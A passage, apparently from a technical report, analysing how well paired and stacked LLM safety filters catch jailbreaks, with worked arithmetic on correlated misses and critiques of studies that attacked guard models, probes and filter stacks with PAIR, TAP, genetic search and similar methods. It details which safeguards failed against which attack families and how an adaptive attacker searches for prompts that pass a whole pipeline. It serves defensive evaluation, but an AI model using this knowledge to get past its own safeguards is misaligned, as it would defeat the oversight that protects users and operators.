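The two examples below each use 1,000 cases and a pair of filters that each catch 500. If the filters missed cases independently, the joint miss rate would be 0.50 × 0.50 = 25% and D would be 75%, but neither pair's D is close to that.

In the complementary pair, each filter specialises. Half of the cases are injections and half are toxic outputs. The input filter catches 90% of the injections and 10% of the toxic outputs, and the output filter does the reverse. If the filters miss independently within each kind, the calculation is:

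| Kind of case | Cases | Input filter misses | Output filter misses | Both miss | Joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 500 | 10% | 90% | 0.10 × 0.90 = 9% | 45 |
| Toxic output | 500 | 90% | 10% | 0.90 × 0.10 = 9% | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 9% | 90 |

The pair misses 90 cases and catches 910, so D is 91%. The output filter catches 82% of what the input filter misses, although it catches only 50% of all cases. φ = (0.09 − 0.25) / 0.25 = −0.64.

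In the overlapping pair, both filters find the same cases easy and the same cases hard. This could happen with jailbreaks, where the prompt and the reply may both be harmful. Each filter catches 95% of the easy half and 5% of the hard half, which might concern subjects that neither filter's training data covered. The table again assumes independence within each kind:

| Kind of case | Cases | Input filter misses | Output filter misses | Both miss | Expected joint misses |
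|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 5% | 5% | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% | 1.25 |
| Hard | 500 | 95% | 95% | 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% | 451.25 |
| All | 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 45.25% | 452.5 |

D is 54.75%. The output filter catches only 9.5% of what the input filter misses, so adding it improves detection by less than five percentage points. φ is (0.4525 − 0.25) / 0.25, or 0.81.

Multiplying the overall miss rates therefore understates one pair's detection by 16 points and overstates the other's by 20. We can't tell from the two 50% scores alone whether the estimate will be too low or too high.

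#### How much depends on independence within each kind

Both tables still multiply miss rates within each kind of case, which assumes that the two filters miss independently there, and that assumption could also be wrong. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) gives a limit that doesn't depend on independence. For each kind of attack, the pair cannot miss more than its better member does. The paper is about intrusion detection systems, which watch a computer network for hostile activity, but the same logic applies to LLM filters.

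In the complementary pair, the better filter for each kind of case misses 10% of that kind. The pair together therefore misses at most 10% overall, so D is between 90% and 100%, depending on how the misses overlap. In the overlapping pair, D is between 50% and 55%. The overall rates alone put D between 50% and 100% for both pairs. A team that has no joint counts can therefore still learn a lot about D from each filter's detection rate for each kind of case.

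The limits narrow this much because the miss rates differ so much between the kinds of cases in the examples. If a team labels its cases by language, for example, and language has little to do with what either filter misses, the rates will be similar in every group and the limits will hardly move. Littlewood and Strigini recommend dividing attacks so that at least one detector has nearly the same chance of missing every attack in a group. Multiplying the two detectors' miss rates within such a group is safe as long as nothing else links their misses on a given attack. They suggest including operating conditions, such as heavy or light network traffic, in the labels because these can affect both detectors at once.

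### How the mix of cases changes the result

Detection rates also depend on how many cases of each kind are in the test set. Suppose the complementary pair faces 900 injections and 100 toxic outputs instead of 500 of each. The filters themselves don't change. Their overall rates are now:

- Input filter: 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 82%
- Output filter: 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 18%

Detection (D) stays at 91% even though the input filter seems much better, because the two filters together still miss 9% of the injections and 9% of the toxic outputs. Removing the output filter, which seems hardly worth running, would cut detection to 82% and let most of the toxic outputs through.

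D is stable here only because the pair happens to miss the same share of both kinds. In general, the joint miss rate is a weighted sum over the kinds of case, which Littlewood and Strigini write out for intrusion detectors. With independence within each kind:

joint miss rate = sum over kinds of (share of cases × input miss rate × output miss rate)

Applying it to the overlapping pair gives very different results for different mixes:

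| Pair and mix | Input filter alone | Output filter alone | D if misses were independent | Actual D | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary, 50% injections | 50% | 50% | 75% | 91% | −0.64 |
| Complementary, 90% injections | 82% | 18% | 85% | 91% | −0.39 |
| Overlapping, 50% easy | 50% | 50% | 75% | 55% | 0.81 |
| Overlapping, 90% easy | 86% | 86% | 98% | 91% | 0.61 |
| Overlapping, 10% easy | 14% | 14% | 26% | 19% | 0.61 |

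If 90% of the cases are easy, the overlapping pair also reaches 91%. A buyer who saw only the joint detection rates could not tell the two pairs apart. But attackers choose what they send, and if they switch from easy attacks to hard ones, the overlapping pair's detection rate drops to 19%. Sending only injections, or trying only to provoke toxic replies, would not help them against the complementary pair.

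φ changes with the mix as well, even though the filters and their behaviour on each kind of case stay the same. A value measured on one test set is therefore not a fixed property of the pair. Littlewood and Strigini criticised tests of intrusion detectors for often reporting only average detection rates, and asked for results by type of attack. Such results let a team work out D for the mix it expects, and then again for a worse one.

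### Why separate detectors miss the same cases

Engineers studied this problem in safety systems long before LLMs. A nuclear plant may have two computers that run separately written programs and can each shut the reactor down. The protection fails only if both programs fail at the same time, just as an attack passes a pair of filters only if both miss it. Engineers hoped that teams who worked without contact would write programs that failed independently.

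Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, review the evidence against that hope. They describe a model by Eckhardt and Lee that starts from how difficult each situation is. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails in situation x. Two programs written independently then both fail in that situation with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all situations gives:

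P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Variance is never negative, so the programs fail together more often than independence would imply, unless every situation is equally difficult. This is because one program's failure is evidence that the situation was hard, and the other program is also more likely to fail in a hard situation.

Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example in which no program fails in 99% of situations, and the chance of failure ranges from 10% to 70% in the remaining 1%. A single program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time (0.58% squared). They fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often, so adding the second program removes only about a third of the failures.

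An experiment by Knight and Leveson in the 1980s found dependence of this kind. They had 27 programs written to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed together clearly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. The groups varied widely, and some were less reliable than some single programs.

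Eckhardt and Lee's model gives both programs the same pattern of difficulty, so it can't describe two filters that look for different things. A later model by Littlewood and Miller gives each program its own pattern. Littlewood and Strigini apply the same idea to intrusion detectors, with θA(x) and θB(x) as the chances that detectors A and B miss attack x:

P(both miss) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

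Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. For the complementary pair with equal numbers of each kind, the covariance is −0.16, which lowers the joint miss rate from 25% to 9%. For the overlapping pair it is 0.2025, which raises the rate to 45.25%.

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish between keeping two defences separate and choosing them for their different strengths. Using separate development teams or computers removes some common causes of failure, but both defences still face the same difficult attacks. They use the term "tailored diversity" for layers that are each strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others. By that standard, buying two filters from different companies is not enough, because both could be weak on the same cases.

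Doctors face a similar problem when they use two tests for one disease and act on a positive result from either. Two tests for the same antibody will both tend to miss a patient infected with a virus a few days ago, because the body has not yet made enough antibody. A test for the virus itself may detect the infection sooner. Two tests are conditionally independent if, among people with the disease, a miss by one doesn't change the probability of a miss by the other, and the same holds for false alarms among people without it.

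The condition matters because two good tests, or two good filters, will often agree in a mixed population simply by being right. Suppose two filters each flag 90% of 1,000 attacks and 10% of 1,000 harmless requests, independently within each group. Both filters flag 810 attacks and 10 harmless requests, or 41% of the total, while each flags 50% alone. The correlation between their flags, φ, is (0.41 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.64. Among the attacks alone it is zero, and multiplying the miss rates gives the correct joint miss rate of 1%. A team that calculates φ from all its traffic would therefore wrongly conclude that the filters have a strong tendency to miss the same attacks.

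### Paired products in conventional security

Companies have long combined antivirus programs and firewalls, and two studies show how such pairs perform. In both, a pair succeeds if either product detects the threat.

Frei (2013), in *Correlation Of Detection Failures*, analysed tests by NSS Labs, a commercial security laboratory, of 37 products from 24 companies. An exploit is code or data that takes advantage of a flaw in software, and the laboratory recorded which exploits each product missed. Frei then calculated the joint failures for 606 pairs. The comparison with independence below squares the average miss rate, so it is approximate:

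| Type of product | Average miss rate alone | Average miss rate in pairs | If misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint protection (antivirus) | 45.4% | 26.0% | about 20.6% |
| Network devices (firewalls and intrusion prevention) | 5.8% | 0.8% | about 0.34% |

Pairing removed about 86% of the misses for the network devices and 43% for the endpoint products. But the network pairs still missed more than twice as many exploits as they would have if the devices' misses were independent. The endpoint figures are less certain because they come from only 43 exploits, while the network tests used between 1,486 and 1,711.

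According to Frei, the misses are shared because most security companies use the same sources of threat data. LLM filters trained on the same public datasets could have the same problem. Lemos (2013) reports in *Stacked Security Tools Detect Less Malware Than Predicted*, a news article on the study, that only 19 of the 606 pairs stopped every exploit. Eight exploits got past all nine firewalls in the 2013 test, so no pair of those firewalls could have stopped them.

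The averages hide large differences between pairs. Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009) show these differences more clearly in *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*. They collected 1,599 malware samples from decoy computers over 178 days and submitted them repeatedly to 32 antivirus engines. They tested only the part of each product that recognises known malware, so the results don't describe the complete products.

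No engine detected everything on its own, but 91 of the 496 possible pairs did, and 163 pairs, about a third, had a lower failure rate than the best single engine. In some other pairs, one engine caught everything its partner caught, so the pair did no better than that engine alone. Real pairs therefore reached both ends of the range for D.

The 91 perfect pairs are weaker evidence of complementary strengths than they appear. Many of the engines were very good on their own, and two that each miss one sample in 1,000 would, if independent, both miss only one in a million. A test with 1,599 samples would probably include no joint misses. Among the six weakest engines, 14 of the 15 possible pairs missed at least 10% of the samples. Some of these six did well with a strong partner, and 11 of the 84 pairs that joined one of them to one of the 14 strongest engines detected every sample.

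*Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making*, a 2024 study of combined malware scanners, found that the best number of scanners is three to seven and that adding more brings smaller gains.

Gashi and colleagues also found that several engines missed samples they had detected on an earlier day, probably because an update had changed their rules. One engine did this with 586 of the 1,599 samples. An update to either filter can also change the four counts, so a team needs to measure the pair again after each update.

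## Why separate detection rates mislead: a study that scored both sides

Xin and colleagues tested real LLM filters and reported both the separate detection rates and the joint result for the same attacks, so we can compare this arithmetic with their results. They posted the study as a preprint in December 2025 and published it in July 2026 in the *Findings* of ACL, a computational linguistics conference. They conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak method they tried, and that earlier studies may have exaggerated the danger by attacking models with no filters. Their tables largely support this, but some of the numbers are easy to misread and a few cannot be right.

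### What the study measured

Xin and colleagues applied ten published attack methods to their 417 harmful prompts and tested the resulting prompts on seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo and five open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They did not test every method on every model, so the tables cover 61 combinations of model and method.

The methods differ in what the attacker needs to know. PAIR, which supplies many of the examples below, uses one language model to write prompts for another. The first model uses the target's reply and a score to try again, until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. AutoDAN also needs access to the target model's internals. None of the ten methods accounted for the filters, including Adaptive, which adapts its prompts to the target model.

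The study tested six filters. Three of them, OpenAI's moderation filter, Llama Guard and the original Prompt Guard, appeared earlier in this report. InjecGuard is an injection detector designed to reduce false alarms. GradSafe examines a language model's internal gradients and can judge only prompts. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was asked whether each text described harmful behaviour.

For each combination, Xin and colleagues report three rates out of the same 417 attempts: the input detection rate (the share of prompts the filter flags), the output detection rate (the share of replies it flags) and the pass rate (the share of attempts in which it flags neither). The output rate includes replies to prompts that the filter already flagged, as in shadow mode. They also report the attack success rate without any filter. GPT-4 judged the replies, rating each from 1 to 10, with instructions to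 give a 10 only to replies that fully carry out the harmful request.

### More attacks pass than independence predicts

The table below compares the reported pass rates for Mistral-7B, one of the open models, under PAIR with the product of the two miss rates:

| Filter | Prompts flagged | Replies flagged | Pass rate if misses were independent | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 87% | 76% | 3% | 9% |
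| OpenAI moderation | 73% | 78% | 6% | 18% |

In both rows, about three times as many attacks get past both checks as the product of the two miss rates predicts. For Llama Guard, that is about 38 of the 417 attempts instead of 13. Its reply check flagged 76% of all attempts but only about 31% of those its prompt check had missed.

For each of these two filters, seven of the nine attack methods run against Mistral-7B had a higher pass rate than independence predicts. Neither filter missed any prompts under Adaptive, so there was nothing to compare. Each filter had one other exception, and both were small. Llama Guard passed 26% under DrAttack, compared with a predicted 29%, and the OpenAI filter passed 25% under ReNeLLM, compared with a predicted 27%.

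A likely reason is that each filter checked both prompts and replies. If Llama Guard is weak on some subject, it may miss both a prompt about that subject and the reply. The study didn't test this explanation, and differences in how blatant the attacks were could have the same effect.

The OpenAI row is less certain than the Llama Guard row because it doesn't match the charts of Mistral-7B results in the ACL version's appendix. In those charts, the filter flags 70% of prompts and 35% of replies under PAIR, and 29% of attempts pass. If the two checks were independent, about 20% would pass, so multiplying the two miss rates still gives too optimistic an estimate. But the output check lowers the miss rate by only one percentage point in the charts, compared with nine in the main table. A team deciding whether to add the output check would need to know which figure is right.

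### Which filter catches the attacks?

"At least one filter" can mean a different filter for each attack, chosen after seeing the results, but an application has to choose its filters beforehand. The OpenAI filter's pass rate ranges from 0% to 81% across the 61 combinations, and Llama Guard's from 0% to 48%.

The conclusion doesn't depend entirely on choosing afterwards, because o3 never passes more than 9% in any combination. But o3 is slow and expensive, and it wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless prompts. On 417 attempts with Crescendo, an attack spread over several turns of conversation, checking both sides with o3 took 7.22 seconds and cost about one cent per attempt, while Llama Guard took 0.028 seconds. These times follow the paper's table, which uses seconds. The paper's text uses milliseconds, but a reasoning model is unlikely to answer in seven milliseconds.

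### Low output detection when the model refuses

Llama Guard flagged 76% of Mistral-7B's replies under PAIR but only 6% of Llama-2's. Most of the difference arose because Mistral-7B gave a harmful reply in 94% of attempts, while Llama-2 did so in 25%. At least three quarters of the Llama-2 replies that the filter checked were therefore not successful attacks, according to the judge. A buyer who saw only the 6% would think the filter barely worked.

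Refusals explain only part of the difference. Even if every Llama-2 reply that Llama Guard flagged was harmful, the filter caught only 6 of the 25 harmful ones (24%), compared with at least 73% on Mistral-7B. Xin and colleagues suggest that when the Llama models do comply, the prompts and replies tend to be less obviously harmful. The judge may also have labeled some harmless replies as harmful. The useful figure is the output detection rate among replies that really are harmful, which Xin and colleagues chart only for Mistral-7B.

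The reverse also happens. Under CodeChameleon, another of the published attacks, Llama Guard flagged 74% of Mistral-7B's replies, although only 42% of the attacks succeeded. According to the appendix charts, flags on unsuccessful attacks accounted for 33 of those 74 percentage points. These flags may be correct, since a reply can contain harmful material and still fall short of what the judge required. Someone would have to read the replies to determine which flags were false alarms.

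### A pass rate higher than the attack success rate

When PAIR attacked Llama-2, the OpenAI filter passed 41% of attempts, although only 25% succeeded with no filter. The pass rate is higher because it includes attempts that the model refused, so at least 16 of the 41 percentage points must come from harmless attempts. The residual harm rate could be anywhere from 0% to 25%, so adding the filter did not make the application more dangerous.

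Xin and colleagues colour a pass rate green if it is below the attack success rate and red if it is above, and they cite the amount of green as a sign that the filters are effective. But the colour depends heavily on the model. A pass rate of 41% is red for Llama-2 under PAIR but would be green for Mistral-7B, where attacks succeed far more often. Filters can therefore look bad because the model itself is good at refusing attacks.

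The charts for Mistral-7B allow a better comparison because they use the judge's verdict to divide the attempts that passed. TAP, in the last row, is a search method related to PAIR, and it tries several versions of a prompt at each step.

| Attack and filter | Attack success rate, no filter | Pass rate | Passed and harmful | Passed but not harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeChameleon, OpenAI moderation | 42% | 64% | 13% | 51% |
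| CodeChameleon, Llama Guard | 42% | 20% | 1% | 19% |
| TAP, OpenAI moderation | 98% | 28% | 27% | 1% |

The OpenAI filter's pass rate was more than twice as high against CodeChameleon as against TAP, but its residual harm rate was about half as high. The two rates are close only under TAP, where nearly every attack succeeds unless a filter stops it.

### The filter that flagged everything

The original Prompt Guard, which flagged every harmless prompt in the study, has a pass rate of zero in most combinations. The first two columns of figures below come from the test on plain prompts, with no jailbreak applied, and the last comes from PAIR attacks on Mistral-7B:

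| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Pass rate under PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% | 18% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 9% |
| Prompt Guard (2024) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 53% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 8% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 0% |

Prompt Guard and o3 tie in the last column, but an application that used Prompt Guard in this way would refuse every customer.

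The way the study ran Prompt Guard probably explains much of this. The model scores "jailbreak" and "injection" separately, but Xin and colleagues added the two scores and flagged any total of at least 0.99. Meta's model card, *Prompt-Guard-86M*, defines the injection label as covering instructions directed at an LLM. Meta recommends that label for third-party data such as web pages, where such instructions are out of place, and the jailbreak label alone for users' messages. A request to write a poem is an instruction to an LLM, so a detector that uses the injection label may well flag it. The result is therefore a fair measure of this configuration, but it is little evidence of how Prompt Guard would perform on users' messages with the recommended label.

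Its output detection rates, which range from 0% to 96%, are even harder to interpret. *Prompt Guard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes the newer version as a screen for prompt text that isn't designed to judge replies.

The false positive rates of the other filters also depend on the harmless prompts used. Xin and colleagues matched theirs to the harmful ones, and one asks for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved. Ordinary traffic is usually easier to classify. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a study of guardrails for encrypted prompts, found that Llama Guard rejected 1.37% of 805 general instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark and 2.2% of 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, which tests for excessive refusal. GradSafe wrongly rejected three of these 1,805 prompts, or 0.17%, compared with 12% of the harmless prompts in Xin and colleagues' test. These differences could also come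 from different model versions and settings, so neither set of figures predicts the false block rate in a particular application.

### Checking the tables against the bounds

Written for the pass rate, the bounds on joint detection become:

max(0, 1 − input rate − output rate) ≤ pass rate ≤ 1 − max(input rate, output rate)

Readers can apply this check to a published table without the underlying data. For GPT-4-Turbo under PAIR, Xin and colleagues report that the OpenAI filter flagged 57% of prompts and 12% of replies, and that 50% of attempts passed. But if the filter flagged 57% of prompts, at most 43% of attempts could have passed. The three figures therefore can't all describe the same 417 attempts. The seven-point excess is equivalent to about 29 attempts.

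The ACL version gives the same three figures as the preprint that Xin and colleagues posted seven months earlier, and does not explain the inconsistency. The cause may be a copying error, because the 12% and the 50% also appear in the corresponding row for GPT-4o, where they are compatible with the input rate of 48%. The rates may also come from different subsets, for example if some calls to the filter failed.

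The same check works on the whole of both tables. Five of the filters judge both sides, which gives 305 sets of three rates. After allowing one percentage point for rounding, 14 of the 305 break the bounds. In twelve the pass rate is too high, and in two it is too low:

| Filter | Sets outside the bounds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 5 of 61 | GPT-4o under Adaptive: flags 76% of prompts but passes 39% of attempts |
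| InjecGuard | 5 of 61 | Llama-2 under CodeChameleon: flags no prompts and 12% of replies but passes nothing |
| Prompt Guard | 3 of 61 | Mistral-7B under DeepInception: flags every prompt but passes 57% of attempts |
| Llama Guard | 1 of 61 | GPT-4-Turbo under ReNeLLM: flags 92% of prompts but passes 21% of attempts |
| o3 | 0 of 61 | |

GradSafe's figures are simpler to check. It takes only prompts as input, so its detection rate and pass rate should add up to 100%. In 15 of the 61 combinations, the sum is off by more than a percentage point, and under DeepInception on Llama 3.1 it is 115%.

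Figures can satisfy the bounds and still be wrong. In the table, when AutoDAN attacks Mistral-7B, o3 flags 23% of prompts and 86% of replies, and 5% of attempts pass, which the bounds allow. But the same three numbers appear for DeepInception, and the appendix charts put o3's input detection rate at 99% for both attacks. The charts also contradict the table on Prompt Guard's results against CodeChameleon prompts aimed at Mistral-7B. Prompt Guard flags all of them and passes nothing in the table, but in the charts it flags none and 55% of attempts pass.

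The charts are also inconsistent with each other. The share of successful attacks should be the same in every chart for a given method and model, because the filters don't change the judge's verdict. But for PAIR on Mistral-7B with the OpenAI filter, it is 94% in the prompt chart, 40% in the reply chart and 72% in the combined chart. This is another reason to distrust both versions of the OpenAI figures for that attack. For Llama Guard under PAIR, the charts match the main table to within a percentage point on all three measures.

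Most of the sets pass the check, and the broad finding that some filters catch most of these attacks does not depend on any single cell. Comparing two cells is much riskier. Publishing the four counts for each combination would be the most direct remedy, since all three rates can be calculated from them and any inconsistency would be obvious.

### What the study leaves open

Xin and colleagues used the same filter on both sides in every test, so they did not test an injection detector on the input together with a harm filter on the output. We can use their separate rates to put bounds on such a pair. Suppose a team put InjecGuard before Mistral-7B and Llama Guard after it. Under PAIR, InjecGuard flags 28% of prompts and Llama Guard flags 76% of replies, so anywhere from 0% to 24% of attacks could pass both filters. If the two filters' misses were independent, 17% would pass, but we have no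 measurement of whether they catch the same attacks or different ones.

All the attacks are jailbreaks aimed at a chat model. The study does not test instructions planted in retrieved documents or agents with tools, and Xin and colleagues name models with tools as a gap. The main tables cover only attackers who did not know about the filters. In a preliminary experiment in the ACL version, the OpenAI filter performed much worse when the attacker adapted.

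All seven target models date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones. The exact versions of some filters are also unclear. The paper describes Llama Guard as a model built on Llama 2, which fits the first version, but links to Llama Guard 3. The instructions for o3 appear under a heading that names o1, an earlier OpenAI model. Anyone trying to repeat the test would have to ask the researchers which versions they used.

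Meta has replaced Prompt Guard with PromptGuard 2, which labels text only "benign" or "malicious". Meta dropped the injection label because it was "too broad to be useful", according to *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the card for the larger version. The new model looks for explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful. The card also lists its score on the measure that averages over all thresholds as 0.998, not the 0.98 in the LlamaFirewall paper. The higher score would put it ahead of the old model on that measure too. Meta still distributes the old model. Its download page showed about 4.5 million downloads in September 2026, although that figure doesn't measure how many applications run it.

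A newer version of Llama Guard is not necessarily better at leaving harmless text alone. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark that tests guards against the safety policies of different fields, includes a set of harmless legal texts. On this set, Llama Guard 4 had a false positive rate of 87.5%, the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had 82.5%, and the first Llama Guard had 0%. The set is probably small, because the rates for individual categories come in steps of ten or twenty points. The first Llama Guard's 0% could also come from flagging almost nothing, harmful or harmless.

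Tests of newer guards still often score inputs and outputs separately. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guards on prompts, final responses, and the reasoning models write before answering. PolyGuard-8B, for example, missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones.

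## Attacking the assembled pipeline instead of its parts

The attackers in Xin and colleagues' main tests did not know that filters were in place. An attacker who does know can search for a prompt that gets past all of them at once, and scoring a fixed set of prompts doesn't measure how often that search succeeds. In their preprint, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran such searches against seven safeguards individually, four pairs, and the whole stack. They also separate three questions that earlier work tended to treat as one.

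### Three quantities that sound alike

The three quantities differ in what the attacker faces:

- **Shared vulnerability:** the attacker works on each safeguard separately, with prompts tailored to it. For which harmful requests does the attacker get past both?
- **Shared misses:** both safeguards receive the same prompt. How often do both miss it?
- **Residual of the assembled stack:** the attacker works on the complete pipeline. How often does a harmful reply come out?

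The formula with φ in the section on arithmetic applies only to shared misses, because it needs both filters to judge the same case.

A small example shows how the three can come apart. Suppose an attacker wants one forbidden answer and can phrase the request in three ways:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Phrasing 1 | passes it | blocks it |
| Phrasing 2 | blocks it | passes it |
| Phrasing 3 | passes it | passes it |

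An attacker who faces only filter A may stop after finding phrasing 1, and one who faces only filter B may stop after finding phrasing 2. The request then counts as a shared vulnerability, because each filter lets some phrasing of it through. But neither phrasing passes both filters, so the rate of shared misses is zero. An attacker who faces both filters has to keep searching, and finds phrasing 3, which passes both.

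If filter B also blocked phrasing 3, the first two results would stay the same, but the attack on the pipeline would fail. If filter B passes phrasing 3 and both separate attackers happen to find that phrasing first, shared misses rise from 0% to 100% while the other two results stay the same.

### Seven safeguards and an attacker who knew about them

Alotaibi and Ahmed took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and ran each search three times with different random seeds, for 300 attempts per safeguard. They chose Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, as their main target because it is easy to attack, and nobody can measure whether two safeguards fail together if the safeguards hardly ever fail. They repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B, which refuses far more readily.

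The attacker knew which safeguard was in place and searched for prompts that worked against it. In the first attack family, a genetic search, the attacker evaluated a median of 720 candidate prompts per request. In the second, a language model rewrote its own prompts after reading the target's replies, with a median of 24 candidates. Searches against a safeguard started from the final prompts of the search against the undefended model, so the defended runs involved more total search than the undefended ones.

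The table gives the attack success rate for each safeguard used alone on Vicuna under the genetic search. An automated grader classified replies as harmful or not.

| Safeguard | What it does | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 72% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks text with unusual surface features, without using a model | 74% |
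| Middle-layer probe | Classifies the prompt from the target's internal states | 73% |
| Early-layer probe | Does the same from an earlier layer | 75% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds a system prompt that encourages refusal | 75% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs slightly altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% |
| Guard model | Classifies both prompt and reply, using 8 billion parameters | 3% |

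Only the guard model made a large difference. The aggregator helped a little, and the other five safeguards were indistinguishable from having none. The guard model checks both the prompt and the reply against a safety policy, so it filters both input and output by itself.

### Agreement with no safeguard installed

To measure shared vulnerability, Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which of the 100 requests succeeded against each safeguard and calculated φ for all 21 pairs of safeguards. For the 15 pairs without the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. On their own, these figures suggest that the six safeguards fail against the same requests.

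They then calculated φ between runs of the same attack on the undefended model. The three pairs of runs gave 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.62, so this attack and these requests produce a φ of about 0.6 even without safeguards. Five of the 15 safeguard pairs exceed that average, but by at most 0.026, far less than the spread of the three control values. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that any two of these safeguards fail together because of how they work.

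That does not show that they fail independently, since independence would put φ near zero. Most of the agreement arises because some requests are easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard is in place. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each request's difficulty by how often it succeeded against the undefended model, then calculated the correlation between two safeguards with difficulty held fixed. The average over the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounts for 71% of the association. The true share may be higher, because three runs per request give only a coarse measure of difficulty. A statistical model fitted to all the runs gives an estimate of 83%.

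Pairs that include the guard model had a φ between 0.01 and 0.11. The guard stopped nearly everything, which leaves very few misses to correlate, so these low values are not good evidence that it complements the others.

The control needs several runs to be reliable. On Llama-2, where only about 15% of attacks succeeded, its three values were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. After two runs, only the 0.50 was available, and it was higher than the value for every pair of safeguards. The third run added the other two values and lowered the average to 0.30, below eight of the pairs. Because the values vary so much, neither comparison is very informative. The share that difficulty explains also fell, to 34%.

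#### A perfect correlation between two filters that did nothing

To measure shared misses, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final prompts from all eight searches (seven against safeguards and one against the bare model) and tested every safeguard on all 800 prompts. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a φ of 1.000, which would normally mean that one of them is redundant.

In fact, neither had blocked any prompts. Both had passed on Vicuna's own replies 800 times out of 800, so each also had a φ of 1.000 with the undefended model. The token-anomaly statistic and the middle-layer probe blocked 7 and 30 of the 800, while the guard model blocked 786. Including the undefended model in the comparison exposes the problem and requires only one more pass over the prompts. This part of the experiment used only one of the three runs, so it can't show how much the values would vary.

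### What got through the assembled stack

Finally, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked complete stacks, in which a single block stops a request. In the table below, the prediction from the parts is the share of requests that succeeded against every member of the stack when each was attacked alone.

| Stack, on Vicuna | Best single member | Predicted from the parts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 3% | 2% | 2% |
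| Six, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and aggregator | 65% | 59% | 66% |

None of the four pairs outperformed its stronger member alone. The six-member stack outperformed its strongest member by about seven percentage points, compared with a predicted seventeen. On Llama-2, 6.3% of attacks succeeded against the same stack and 5.3% against the refusal-priming prompt alone, so the other five members added no measurable protection.

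The percentages correspond to 7 successful attacks in 300 attempts on the full stack, compared with 9 on the guard model alone and 5 predicted. Differences that small could easily be chance, so the result shows that the full stack was hard to attack, but not that the six other safeguards helped. On Llama-2, no attack on the full stack succeeded, while 1.3% got past the guard model alone.

#### Why the prediction was too optimistic

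Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between the safeguards, but their own control suggests another cause. A request counts towards the prediction only if every separate search succeeded on it, and a search can fail through bad luck, which gives the same result as a safeguard that worked.

We can estimate the size of this effect from the three undefended runs. They succeeded on about 74% of requests, and φ between any two of them averaged 0.62, so the share on which two runs both succeeded was about:

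0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

So the method would predict 67% for two safeguards that don't exist, when the true figure is 74%. That seven-point error is about as large as the gaps for the four pairs. Running six separate searches increases the chance of an unlucky one, which would lower the prediction further. Interactions may still contribute, but the gaps in the table are not good evidence of them.

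Under either explanation, attacking each filter separately and combining the results makes a pipeline look safer than it is. A team can reduce the error by repeating each search and counting a request as vulnerable if any run succeeds, but only an attack on the assembled pipeline measures what its users would face.

### Why one attack gives an incomplete picture

The genetic search succeeded in 3% of attempts against the guard model. The second attack family succeeded in 19%, with a thirtieth of the search budget. Of the 64 attempts that succeeded under either family, 55 did so only under the second. The smaller budget can't explain the higher success rate, so the difference must come from the kind of prompt each search produces.

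The guard looks even weaker when compared with the undefended model. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of the second family's attempts failed against the guard. But 78% failed with no safeguard. The searches were separate and the one against the guard had a head start, so the guard's contribution may be larger than three percentage points. It was certainly much smaller than its 3% under the genetic search suggests.

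The ranking of the safeguards changed too. The refusal-priming prompt, which had no measurable effect on the genetic search, cut success under the second family from 22% to 7%, the lowest rate of all seven. A team that tested with the genetic search alone would have kept the guard and dropped the priming prompt. The likelihood filter's results varied even more by attack. It blocked every prompt in a fixed attack computed in advance but none from the genetic search.

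#### Blocking attacks that would have failed anyway

Adding the middle-layer probe to Llama-2 barely changed which attacks succeeded (φ = 0.965 between results with and without the probe). The probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, which a vendor could report as a 64% detection rate, but Llama-2 would have refused most of those prompts without it.

The token-anomaly statistic blocked fewer prompts than the probe, 295 of the 800, but prevented much more harm, as indicated by its φ of 0.520 with the undefended model. A tester can detect this difference by also running the blocked prompts through the model with its filters off and grading the replies.

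#### When a safeguard seems to help the attacker

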